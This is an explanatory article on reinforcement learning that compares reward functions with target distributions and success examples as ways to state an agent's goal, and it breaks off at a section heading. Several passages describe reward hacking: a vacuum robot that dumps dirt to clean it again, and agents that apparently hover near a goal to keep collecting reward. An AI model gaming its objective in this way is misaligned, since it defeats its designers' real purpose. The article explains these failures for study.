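# Specifying an AI agent's goal by a target distribution or by examples instead of a reward function

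## Rewards, goals and the states an agent visits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Usually, a designer writes a formula, the reward function, that scores what happens, and training adjusts the agent until its score is high. In a smaller line of research, the designer instead describes the situations the agent should bring about, either as a distribution (how much time to spend in each situation) or as a few examples of the finished task. Training then adjusts the agent until its behavior resembles the description. Researchers disagree about whether this makes goals easier to state correctly, and some doubt that it makes a substantive difference.

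### States, policies and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, as the training method represents it, so it can leave out much of the agent's surroundings. In the second edition of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state includes only whether its battery is high or low, and not the people in the office or the number of cans left on the desks. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. It assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The can robot's policy might be to search for cans whenever the battery is high and, when it is low, to recharge nine times out of ten.

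A *reward function* is a formula that gives each state or action a number, and training pushes the agent to make the sum of those numbers large. The can robot receives 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Designers often discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, which keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing such a sum. They defend it mostly by pointing out that designers have found suitable rewards for walking, escaping mazes and playing chess.

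*Reward misspecification* occurs when a reward function gives a high score to behaviour its author does not want. The standard example is a vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995) note in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will carry in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) retell the example in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, with a robot that repeatedly dumps dirt on the ground and picks it up.

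A robot needs only a simple strategy to exploit a reward for removing dirt. Suppose the floor is one square, dirty at the start, and the robot has ten steps. A robot that cleans the square and then stands still earns one point, while one that cleans on the odd steps and dumps the dirt on the even ones earns five. Slides from Drake University's *CS143*, an artificial intelligence course, compare this measure with one that awards a point for every clean square at every time step and subtracts a point for each move. Without the penalty for moving, the robot that stands still earns ten points under the second measure, and the one that dumps dirt still earns five. The slides recommend scoring the condition of the environment rather than the agent's activity. Russell and Norvig had already explained that designers fail to do this because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor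 is.

The dumping is a case of *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the stated measure while failing the purpose behind it. A misspecified reward can also fail by giving the agent no reason to improve. Sutton and Barto describe an exercise in which a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and shows no improvement after much training. The reward leaves out speed, so escaping at step 10 earns the same total as escaping at step 10,000.

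### Where an agent spends its time

An agent's *visitation distribution* is the share of its time that it spends in each state when it follows a given policy. For example, if an agent starts at the left end of a three-cell corridor, walks right and stays at the right end, it spends 1 of its first ten steps in the left cell, 1 in the middle and 8 in the right. Its visitation distribution over those ten steps is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). When chance affects which states the agent visits, these shares can vary from run to run. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain the distribution as the frequencies one would count over infinitely many runs.

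For tasks with no fixed end, researchers use a discounted version:

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, read the formula as the distribution of the agent's state after a random number of steps. This number is drawn by stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and an agent that stays in the right-hand cell for ever once it arrives, the shares are (0.1, 0.09, 0.81), close to the plain count.

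Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, write the expected discounted reward as the average reward under the visitation distribution, divided by 1 − γ. If the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give 0, the corridor agent collects 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1. Two policies with the same visitation distribution therefore have the same expected discounted reward whenever the reward depends only on the state. The distribution does not record the order of visits. For example, five steps in one cell followed by five in the next give the same undiscounted shares of time as ten steps alternating between the two.

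### A state to reach, or a score to raise

In this literature, "goal" can mean either a condition of the world to reach or a quantity to maximize. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, which is a condition, and the task is finished once the floor is clean. The total dirt collected is a quantity, and more of it always counts as better, so there may be no point at which the task is finished.

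This contrast predates reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto trace their project to A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist with the US Air Force, who thought that earlier theories of intelligence relied too heavily on equilibrium-seeking processes such as the body's self-regulation. He held that systems that maximise something are fundamentally different from those that seek equilibrium, and that maximising systems were the key to building intelligent machines. Reinforcement learning was built on this view. Asking an agent to bring about a described condition and stop there brings back part of the equilibrium-seeking approach.

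In practice the two senses mix. Researchers who want an agent to reach a place commonly train it with a reward of 1 at that place and 0 everywhere else. The designer ultimately cares about which states the trained agent heads for, and the reward is one way to influence that.

### Three ways to state a goal without a reward

A designer can name one goal state. A *goal-conditioned agent* takes a goal as input along with the current state and learns to reach whichever goal it is given. In one test by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a point drawn at random from a circle around its start. The designer doesn't have to write a reward for each destination, because every state defines its own task. The agent can also learn from failed attempts. In hindsight relabelling, a common technique that Zhang and Stadie describe, training treats a state the agent passed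 through on a failed run as though it had been the goal.

Asking an agent to "reach" a state is ambiguous. Fu and colleagues note that a designer might want an event to happen at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. An agent balancing on a unicycle has to stay balanced at every step, while an agent travelling to a destination usually has to arrive only once.

Many tasks cannot be reduced to reaching a single state. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, give the example of a robot that packs items into a box. The task depends on where the items are relative to the box, and the box can be anywhere, so a single goal state would specify far more than the task requires.

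Another option is to supply *success examples*, which are states where the task has been accomplished, without the steps that led to them. For opening a door, these are observations with the door open. For the packing robot, they might be pictures of full boxes in different places. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns from such states to predict future success. The paper points out that the person who supplies the examples need not be able to do the task the way the agent must. The person may have two arms where the robot has one, or may find the pictures on the internet. Imitation learning requires more, because it uses demonstrations of an expert carrying out the task.

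The remaining option is a *target distribution*, which is the visitation distribution (or distribution of outcomes) that the designer asks the agent to produce. *Distribution matching* means training a policy to bring its visitation distribution close to the target. For the box, Nasiriany and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution in which the positions of the items vary together with the position of the box. Their agent seeks out states that are likely under this distribution rather than matching it. In the corridor, with the target (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), an agent that seeks likely states walks to the right-hand cell and stays, because that cell has the highest probability. A matching agent divides its ten steps 2, 2 and 6 among the cells.

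A single goal state is a special case of both a target distribution and a set of success examples. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their example-based problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning when the user provides just one success state. As a target distribution, a single goal puts all the probability on that state, which mathematicians call a Dirac or delta distribution. Nasiriany and colleagues describe goal-reaching this way, and so do Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) in *f-Policy Gradients*, a method that trains a policy directly on its distance from the target. In the corridor, the target is now (0, 0, 1), but an agent that starts at the left end must spend at least one step in each of the other two cells, so in ten steps it can do no better than (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Because the agent can't match the target exactly, a great deal depends on how one measures the difference.

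### Measuring the mismatch

A *divergence* is a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Most of the methods in this field draw on one family, the f-divergences, which Zhang and Stadie define for distributions P and Q by averaging f(P/Q) over Q, where f is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with f(1) = 0. States on which P and Q agree therefore add nothing. The best-known members are the two orders of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

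$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{target}) = \sum_s \text{agent}(s)\,\ln\frac{\text{agent}(s)}{\text{target}(s)}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{agent}) = \sum_s \text{target}(s)\,\ln\frac{\text{target}(s)}{\text{agent}(s)}$$

Suppose the target distribution is equal time in two cells, (0.5, 0.5), but the agent spends its time in proportions (0.9, 0.1). KL(agent‖target) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37. In the other order, KL(target‖agent) is 0.5 ln 0.56 + 0.5 ln 5, or 0.51. The values differ because the first averages its log ratios using the agent's distribution as weights, while the second uses the target's.

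KL(agent‖target) averages over the states the agent visits. It is large when the agent spends time where the target puts little or no probability, but it increases little when the agent neglects parts of the target. KL(target‖agent) averages over the states that have probability under the target, so it is large when the agent neglects any of them but increases little when the agent occasionally strays elsewhere. For example, if the agent never enters the second cell, KL(agent‖target) rises only to 0.69, while KL(target‖agent) is infinite. In the corridor with all the target probability on the right-hand cell, KL(target‖agent) is only 0.22, but KL(agent‖target) is infinite because the agent cannot avoid two cells where the target probability is zero. Agarwal and colleagues prevent these infinities by replacing the zeros with a small positive number.

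Ghasemipour and colleagues describe KL(agent‖target) as mode-seeking and KL(target‖agent) as mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Suppose half of a group of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the learner's policy can represent only one peak. Minimising KL(agent‖target) tends to place that peak on one side, while minimising KL(target‖agent) tends to stretch it across both, with much of its weight in the middle, where the obstacle is. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, favour KL(agent‖target) because, they argue, copying any one mode is enough in many tasks. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) cites the danger of the stretched behaviour as a common argument for the same choice. The preference seems right for the drivers but less convincing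 for a guard robot that should divide its time between two doors, where abandoning one door is the failure to avoid and gives a KL(agent‖target) of only 0.69.

The papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently for KL divergence, so the only safe way to specify the order is to write it out. Ghasemipour and colleagues, whose target is the expert's behaviour, call KL(agent‖expert) "reverse" and the opposite order "forward". Agarwal and colleagues label KL(agent‖target) "forward" in their list of divergences, but call the same order "reverse" when they discuss distributions over whole runs.

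The disagreements begin with these questions. Does describing the desired states avoid the errors designers make when writing rewards, or do they make the same errors in the description? If a target distribution can be rewritten as a reward, do the two approaches still differ? Are examples of states in which the task is done enough to determine what made them successes? A target distribution assigns a probability to every state, so what has its author asked for regarding states they never considered? If a trained classifier measures success, can the agent exploit it as it would a hand-written reward, as Fu and colleagues warn? When the specification is wrong, does an agent that matches it do less harm than one that maximises it?

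## The case for a target distribution in place of a reward

The obvious reward for reaching a goal is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. This matches what the designer wants, but an agent that starts far away receives only zeros, so it can't distinguish promising attempts from useless ones. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, hints such as a small reward for each step that brings the agent closer. But if a wall separates the agent from the goal, and the agent must move away from the goal to reach the only door, these hints may lead it to press up against the wall and stay there.

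Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the reward with distribution matching. The mismatch with the target guides the agent at every step, so nobody has to write a hint. They also claim more broadly that doing without rewards can help their method "avoid issues that arise with reward misspecification."

The broader claim is plausible for at least one kind of mistake. A distribution over states can describe only how the world should be. If the state records only the condition of the floor, the designer of a vacuum robot cannot use a target distribution to ask it to collect as much dirt as possible. A robot that kept dumping dirt to collect it again would match a clean-floor target poorly. A reward for clean squares also discourages dumping, but a designer who writes rewards could still choose to reward the amount of dirt collected.

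### Matching as a way to explore

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, used distribution matching to teach an agent to explore before it had any task. "State marginal" is their term for the visitation distribution. They minimise KL(agent‖target), which amounts to raising the average, over the states the agent visits, of

$$\ln \text{target}(s) - \ln \text{agent}(s)$$

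If the corridor agent divides its time (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) between the left, middle and right cells when the target is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the left and middle cells each score 0.69 and the right cell scores −0.29. Training therefore pushes the agent to spend more time in the left and middle cells. Without the second term, which subtracts the log of the agent's own share of time in each cell, the agent would only seek the cell with the highest target probability.

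Because the scores change whenever the policy does, training can oscillate. In a small gridworld, Lee and colleagues' agent and its running estimate of where it had been kept alternating between the left and right halves. They stopped this by fitting the estimate to the states visited by all earlier policies and keeping those policies. The finished agent picks one of them at random at the start of each episode, so the collection as a whole matches the target even if no individual policy does.

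Lee and colleagues point out that a designer can write safety into the target by giving dangerous states a low probability. The target doesn't have to be achievable, and it needs less detail than a demonstration. For a simulated robot arm with a block on a table, their target was uniform over all positions of the arm and block, except that states with the block on the floor got little probability. This is a direct way to ask for wide exploration without knocking the block off the table. In the code, though, they computed the target by exponentiating a reward function, so it still depended on a hand-written formula.

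The resulting agents explored well. Lee and colleagues trained a three-fingered robot hand in simulation five times, each time then letting it turn a real knob for 100 episodes. It turned the knob further in both directions than an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that encourages random actions. On the simulated arm, the exploring agent's success rate at finding hidden goals was 20% higher than the next best method's. Without averaging over past policies, it did about as well as that method, so the averaging contributed to its success.

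### Goals the agent has never reached

A single goal state is a harder target than an even spread, because an untrained agent may never have visited it. Divergences such as KL compare the agent's distribution with the target one state at a time and ignore how far apart the states are. If all the target probability is on the right-hand cell of the corridor, KL(agent‖target) is infinite both for an agent that stays in the left cell and for one that stays in the middle, although the second agent is closer to the goal.

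Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to move one distribution onto another. If work is counted in steps along the shortest route, the agent in the left cell is at distance 2 and the one in the middle at distance 1. Their method, AIM for short, counts the steps the agent would be expected to take under its own policy:

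$$W = \sum_s \text{agent}(s)\, d(s, \text{goal})$$

where d(s, goal) is the expected number of steps from s to the goal. For the agent that spends (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) of its time in the three cells and always walks right, W is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.3. Durugkar and colleagues prove that when actions have predictable effects, the policy with the smallest W is also the best policy under the reward of 1 at the goal.

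Estimating those step counts directly is hard, so AIM trains a second network that gives every state a number. Training raises the number at the goal and lowers it in the states the agent visits, and penalises the network when the number changes by more than 1 in a single step. As a result, the number rises towards the goal along routes the agent can take. The agent's reward for each step is the number for the state it reaches, minus a constant.

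Durugkar and colleagues tested AIM in a gridworld like the one with the wall, where the agent has to walk round a room to find its doorway. AIM learned the route within 100 updates. Agents rewarded only at the goal, or for straight-line closeness to it, failed even with up to five times as much experience. Over six random seeds, AIM also sped up learning on three of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, by nearly as much as a reward based on the true distance. The exception was a task in which the arm strikes an object once to slide it to the goal.

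AIM still gives the agent a reward, though a learned one, and the same experiments suggest why that might worry a designer. Durugkar and colleagues also tried FAIRL, a method by Ghasemipour and colleagues that converts a KL divergence into a reward. It failed on all four arm tasks. Episodes ended when the agent reached the goal, and the reward was positive nearby, so Durugkar and colleagues suspect that the agent hovered just short of the goal to keep collecting reward. When they rescaled the reward so that it was always negative, FAIRL did about as well as AIM. If their explanation is right, converting a good target into a reward was enough to create an opportunity for reward hacking.

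### Describing only what matters

Nasiriany and colleagues focused more on what a distribution can express. Their agent takes the distribution as an input, so one policy can pursue many goals. In the box-packing example, let x be the position of an item and y the position of the box. The bell-shaped distribution has a log-likelihood of roughly −k(x − y)², with k positive. An item at 3 with the box at 3 scores as well as an item at 7 with the box at 7. If the distribution has a wide spread along one part of the state, that part has little effect on the score.

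In one experiment, a simulated arm had to put a red block in a box and ignore three other blocks. Nasiriany and colleagues fitted a target distribution to a few dozen examples of success, and the agent often performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. In a longer task, the arm had to put all four blocks in the box, with a separate distribution for each block. The agent using these distributions got further than a goal-conditioned agent that aimed straight for the final arrangement, even though the latter trained on an accurate measure of its distance from the goal. The comparison somewhat favored the first agent, because only it had examples of the intermediate stages.

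DisCo RL is good evidence that distributions are a convenient way to describe goals. However, its agent maximises log-likelihood under the goal distribution as a reward instead of trying to match the distribution, so the paper provides no evidence for matching.

### How f-policy gradients work

The method of Agarwal and colleagues, *f*-policy gradients, goes further than these in removing the reward. It adjusts the policy directly to reduce

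$$J = D_f(p_{\text{agent}} \,\|\, p_{\text{goal}})$$

where p_agent is the visitation distribution, p_goal is the target and D_f is any f-divergence. Up to a constant factor, the gradient (the direction in which J rises fastest as the network's parameters change) is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\left(\sum_t f'\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{agent}}(s_t)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s_t)}\right)\right)\right]$$

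The average is over runs of the current policy π. The first bracket is the change to the network that would make the actions in a given run more likely. The second adds up a weight for every state in the run. Here f′ is the slope of the function f that defines the divergence. Training moves against the gradient, which shifts probability from runs with high total weight to runs with low total weight.

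Ordinary policy-gradient methods have the same form, with the sum of rewards in the second bracket. Agarwal and colleagues argue that −f′ is nevertheless not a reward, because the weight of a state depends on how often the current policy visits it. The weight therefore changes with every update, and following their gradient is not the same as maximising the expected total of −f′. A short summary by Agarwal, Durugkar and colleagues, also titled *f-Policy Gradients*, describes the term as "not reward but simply a weight", which is low at the goal and in states the agent seldom visits.

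The second of those properties is what drives exploration. Take KL(agent‖target), for which f(u) = u ln u and the weight is 1 + ln(p_agent/p_goal). In the corridor, let the goal be the right-hand cell, with the zeros elsewhere replaced by 0.01, so that the target is (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Here are the weights for an agent that has never seen the goal, and for the same agent after it has begun to find it:

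| | Left cell | Middle cell | Goal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time, early | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight, early | 5.25 | 4.40 | none recorded |
| Share of time, later | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight, later | 4.69 | 4.91 | −1.28 |

Early on, the middle cell has the lower weight because the agent goes there less, so training makes runs that linger there more likely. From the middle, the agent has a better chance of reaching the goal by accident. With a reward of 1 at the goal, every early run would have scored zero, and the agent would have learned nothing from them. Once the agent has reached the goal, the weight there is far below the others, so training shifts the policy toward it.

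This requires the small number that replaces the zeros. Agarwal and colleagues also derive the gradient for an exact point goal. That gradient depends on how often each run visits the goal, so a batch in which no run reaches the goal provides no signal, just as with the simple reward.

In each round of training, the program picks goals, lets the agent attempt them and records the states it visits. It then estimates p_agent with a *kernel density estimator*, which places a small smooth bump on each visited state and adds the bumps up. It uses this estimate to compute the weight of every recorded state, then updates the policy several times. Because the estimate applies to the policy that collected the data, the program limits how far each round of updates can move the policy and must collect new runs for the next round. The method therefore needs a lot of data.

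### What the guarantee covers

Their Theorem 5.1 says that, for some divergences, the policy that minimises J is also the optimal policy, meaning the one that spends the largest possible share of its time at the goal. The proof takes a point goal g, for which the divergence reduces to

$$D_f = f(p(g)) + f'(\infty)\,(1 - p(g))$$

where p(g) is the agent's share of time at the goal and f′(∞) is the limit of the slope of f for very large inputs. The derivative with respect to p(g) is f′(p(g)) − f′(∞). A convex function's slope never decreases, so this difference is never positive, and more time at the goal never increases the divergence.

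The argument requires f′(∞) to be finite. It is finite for KL(target‖agent), total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The corridor agent that walks straight to the goal has a KL(target‖agent) of 0.22 and a total variation of 0.2. Any policy that spends less time at the goal does worse on both.

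The theorem does not cover KL(agent‖target) or the χ² divergence, because f′(∞) is infinite for both. Agarwal and colleagues show that minimising KL(agent‖target) also rewards the agent for spreading its visits widely, so the trained agent may spend less time at the goal than it could.

By the theorem, the matching agent ends up with the same best policy as an agent rewarded with 1 at the goal, so any advantage has to come during learning. The proof is for an exact point goal, but the exploration signal needs a smoothed one, so the theorem does not quite cover the practical method. The strength of that signal also depends heavily on which KL divergence is used. For the early agent in the table, KL(target‖agent) gives weights of about −0.014 on the left and −0.033 in the middle, a difference of about 0.02, compared with 0.85 for KL(agent‖target).

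### Gridworld, mazes and a robot arm

Agarwal and colleagues first used the gridworld from the AIM paper. After 500 policy updates, agents trained with either order of KL had learned to get around the wall. The agent trained with KL(target‖agent) concentrated its visits as the theorem predicts, while the one trained with KL(agent‖target) kept its visits more spread out. AIM also succeeded, but generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) did not, even though its agent had an added incentive to vary its actions.

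GAIL relies on a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the agent's states from goal states. The agent earns more reward for states that the classifier mistakes for goals. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from states without recorded actions, describes this as one of the two main ways to match distributions. The method works well when the agent's states and the target's overlap, a requirement researchers call a *coverage assumption*. If they don't overlap, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and it may give every state the agent visits nearly the same low score, which leaves the agent no reason to go one way rather than another.

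The next tests used Point Maze, in which the agent applies forces to push a ball through a maze, with a new start and goal in each episode. The three mazes increased in difficulty. The competing agents all used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward at the goal. One used only that reward, and the others added shaping rewards learned by AIM, GAIL, FAIRL or AIRL, a related discriminator method. Agarwal and colleagues averaged success rates over 100 episodes and three seeds. Their method, with KL(agent‖target), did well in all three mazes and beat the learned shaping rewards in the two harder ones. Several of those rewards did worse than no shaping.

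One baseline used the weight from Agarwal and colleagues' gradient as a shaping reward, and it performed poorly. This supports their claim that the weight is not a reward, at least in practice. A designer who used the weight as a reward in a standard algorithm would lose most of the benefit.

In those mazes the start and goal could be anywhere, so the agent's states overlapped with the goals, as the discriminator methods require. Agarwal and colleagues then removed this overlap. They drew starts and goals from regions far apart in a harder version of Point Maze, and added FetchReach, where a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a given point. Their method outperformed GAIL and AIM, and its results varied much less from seed to seed.

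AIM's poor performance is surprising because Durugkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance specifically for distributions that don't overlap. Durugkar and Stone co-wrote both papers, and the second lists coverage near the goal among AIM's requirements. A likely reason is that AIM checks the steepness of its slope only on steps the agent has recently taken, so nothing keeps the slope pointing the right way between the explored region and a distant goal.

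Among the divergences, KL(agent‖target) did best in the three original mazes and χ² came second, though neither has the guarantee of Theorem 5.1. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to exploration, since both divergences encourage the agent to spread out, and an agent that keeps looking does better in large mazes. The ranking is tentative because it is based on only three seeds.

None of these experiments tests the broad claim about reward misspecification, because every agent received the correct goal and the reward of 1 at the goal was also correct. The competitors' problems came from the shaping, which in the mazes was learned by other algorithms, not written by a person who had made a mistake. The clearest failure of a hand-written hint is the straight-line distance in the AIM gridworld. Together, the results show that matching can let a designer do without hints that may mislead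 the agent. If the designer had named the wrong cell as the goal, the matching agent would still have gone there as efficiently as it could.

The experiments also use only one goal at a time. Agarwal and colleagues leave target distributions with several peaks to future work, although those are the targets for which a distribution can specify more than a single goal state can. *Learning from Observation* warns that an agent can match the share of time an expert spends in each state without behaving like the expert, which is one reason many methods match pairs of successive states instead.

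### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Some later work removes the reward without using a divergence. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent receives a single goal state and no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. It learns which states tend to follow which others, and chooses actions to maximise the discounted probability of being at the goal. For a point goal, this is the quantity Theorem 5.1 is about. The agent explores towards the goal because of how it learns to represent states, so smoothing a target is not the only way to avoid the problem of zeros.

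*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with several goals at once. Its method aims for a policy that visits all rewarding states about equally often, and the agent has to discover which states those are. This is close to the case that Agarwal and colleagues left open, but here a reward marks the goals, because the method is meant for use when nobody can write down the target distribution in advance.

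Density estimation is another weak point, since adding up bumps becomes impractical when a state is an image. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, want an agent to cover its surroundings evenly before it has a task, as Lee and colleagues did. They note that an even target may be undefined in an unbounded space, expensive to estimate and impossible to achieve. Their method avoids both the target and the density estimate. With a finite number of states N, the squared distance between the agent's shares and an even spread is

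$$\sum_s \left(\text{agent}(s) - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^2 = \sum_s \text{agent}(s)^2 - \tfrac{1}{N}$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so minimising the sum of squares is enough. For larger problems, a learned measure of similarity between states replaces exact identity. The tests covered simple navigation tasks, some with images as input.

An agent can reach a target distribution without staying at it. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) gives conditions under which the best policy brings the distribution to the target over time and holds it there after small disturbances. The policy takes the current distribution as part of its input. In a test with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this feedback helped regulate the distribution of running speeds. The practical version still uses rewards, computed from the target,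 to train the policy with standard algorithms.

The closest successor to *f*-policy gradients is a method for image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, and engineers usually tune the settings for those steps by trying hundreds of combinations. In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) train a policy to choose the settings at each step. A half-finished picture has no obvious reward, so they match the distribution of intermediate pictures to that of real photographs with the corresponding amount of noise. Their gradient has nearly the same form as the *f*-policy gradient of Agarwal and colleagues, which they criticise for high variance over long runs. They return to using a discriminator to estimate the ratio of the two distributions.

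A collection of photographs is a target with many peaks, unlike a point in a maze. As expected, on one set of small images, KL(target‖agent) gave more varied pictures, while KL(agent‖target) gave more realistic pictures that covered less of the range. The results mostly matched or slightly improved on hand-tuned settings, with some exceptions. In one comparison on faces, for example, the usual error score was 3.04, against 2.60 for the baseline (lower is better). On a set of ImageNet pictures, training the policy took about an eighteenth of the computation of a search over 512 combinations of settings, though a coarse search over 25 would have taken slightly less than the training.

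Bourdrez and colleagues supply the target distribution as a set of photographs instead of writing it down. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) similarly uses human-written responses to specify the target for a language model. Its method, PARED, converts each response into a list of numerical features and matches the distribution of those features. In principle, it could instead match the distribution of whole responses, or of each next word given the text so far. PARED treats two responses with the same features as the same, so the choice of features determines which aspects of human writing the model has to reproduce.

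## The case for showing examples of success

Almost anyone can photograph an open door, but few people could write down a probability distribution over a door's positions. Eysenbach and colleagues compare specifying a task with examples to building an image classifier. To detect aeroplanes instead of cars, an engineer changes the training pictures and can keep the same loss function. The researchers want a robot's task to depend on data in the same way.

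Examples can be very easy to make. In one simulated task, a robot has to clear an object off a table. To produce pictures of success, researchers deleted the object from the scene and put the gripper in a random position, so nobody had to clear the table. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used 50 examples for each task on a real robot arm. The examples for opening a drawer and a door took less than a minute to collect.

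### Why not a demonstration or a single goal?

A person might record a demonstration for imitation learning by moving a robot's arm by hand while the robot logs its joint angles and torques, as *Learning from Observation* describes. Copying recorded actions works only if the learner's body responds as the demonstrator's did, so a slow robot cannot imitate a fast one this way. Some methods don't need the actions, but they still need the sequence of states. With success examples, the agent has to find its own way to the goal, so it can't pick up a demonstrator's bad habits and may find a better way.

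The drawback of giving the agent only examples of success is that it has to work out for itself how to succeed. As Ablett and colleagues point out, a picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long series of actions that loaded it.

A single goal state is also easy to supply, but it is too specific for tasks like the box packing described earlier. Eysenbach and colleagues built an even clearer case, in which a robot must reach for an object whose size changes in every episode. The robot can't resize the object, so it can't reproduce any of the example pictures it was given. But pictures with objects of different sizes indicate that size doesn't matter and that the gripper should be at the object, neither of which is clear from one picture.

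### How recursive classification works

Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm is called *recursive classification of examples*, or RCE. Let e be 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise, and let p(e = 1 | s) be the probability that state s counts as solved. RCE aims to maximise the probability of future success. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, this is

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \rho(s' \mid s,a)\; p(e=1 \mid s')$$

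where ρ(s′ | s, a) is the discounted visitation distribution counted from that moment. In the three-cell corridor, suppose that only the right-hand cell counts as success, γ is 0.9 and the agent always walks right. Then q is 0.81 from the left cell, 0.9 from the middle and 1 from the right.

If the designer knew p(e = 1 | s), the probability that state s is successful, they could use it as an ordinary reward. But they have only examples of successful states, so earlier methods such as VICE, by Fu and colleagues, train a classifier to recognise success and use its output as a reward. RCE instead trains a classifier to predict *future* success and has no separate reward model.

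Call the classifier's output C(s, a). Ideally, its positive cases would be state-action pairs that later led to success, and its negative cases would be pairs drawn from all of the agent's experience. If the positives are weighted by the overall probability of success, a perfect classifier satisfies

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = q(s,a)$$

Certain success therefore corresponds to an output of 0.5 and not 1. In the corridor, the outputs are about 0.45, 0.47 and 0.5.

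The difficulty is that the examples show only how things ended, so there is no list of the earlier states and actions that led to success. RCE gets round this by splitting future success into two parts, success now and success from the next state onwards. Training adjusts the classifier to make the following quantity large:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\ln C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{experience}}\big[\gamma w \ln C(s,a) + \ln(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

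Here w is the classifier's own odds, C/(1 − C), at the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take there.

The first term raises the output at the success examples. A picture of an open door doesn't include an action, so RCE takes one from the current policy. The last term, ln(1 − C), lowers the output for everything in the agent's experience, and the middle term raises it again wherever the next state looks promising. When the corridor agent steps from the middle cell to the right one, w is 1, and the middle and last terms balance at an output of 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. For a step from the left cell to the middle one, w is then 0.9, and the terms balance at 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. The prediction of success thus spreads backwards from the examples one step at a time.

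The full algorithm repeatedly runs the policy to collect experience, updates the classifier, and shifts the policy toward the actions the classifier rates highest.

### What the proofs cover

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Eysenbach and colleagues show that a perfect classifier obeys a similar equation:

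$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

The first term on the right takes the place of the usual reward. Nobody has to supply its value, because training on the success examples has the same effect on average.

From this they prove that RCE converges when the classifier is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In that case RCE's average update is identical to a step of value iteration, a standard algorithm known to converge. They also prove that switching to the actions a perfect classifier rates highest never lowers the probability of future success.

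These guarantees have limits. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks, which the experiments use. The equation also assumes that the person who supplied the examples visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's data, although Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a worst-case version without this assumption. Finally, the training objective omits a constant, the overall frequency of success. Omitting it multiplies all the odds by the same factor. This does not change the ranking of actions, but the odds can no longer be read as probabilities.

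### Seven tasks, 200 examples each

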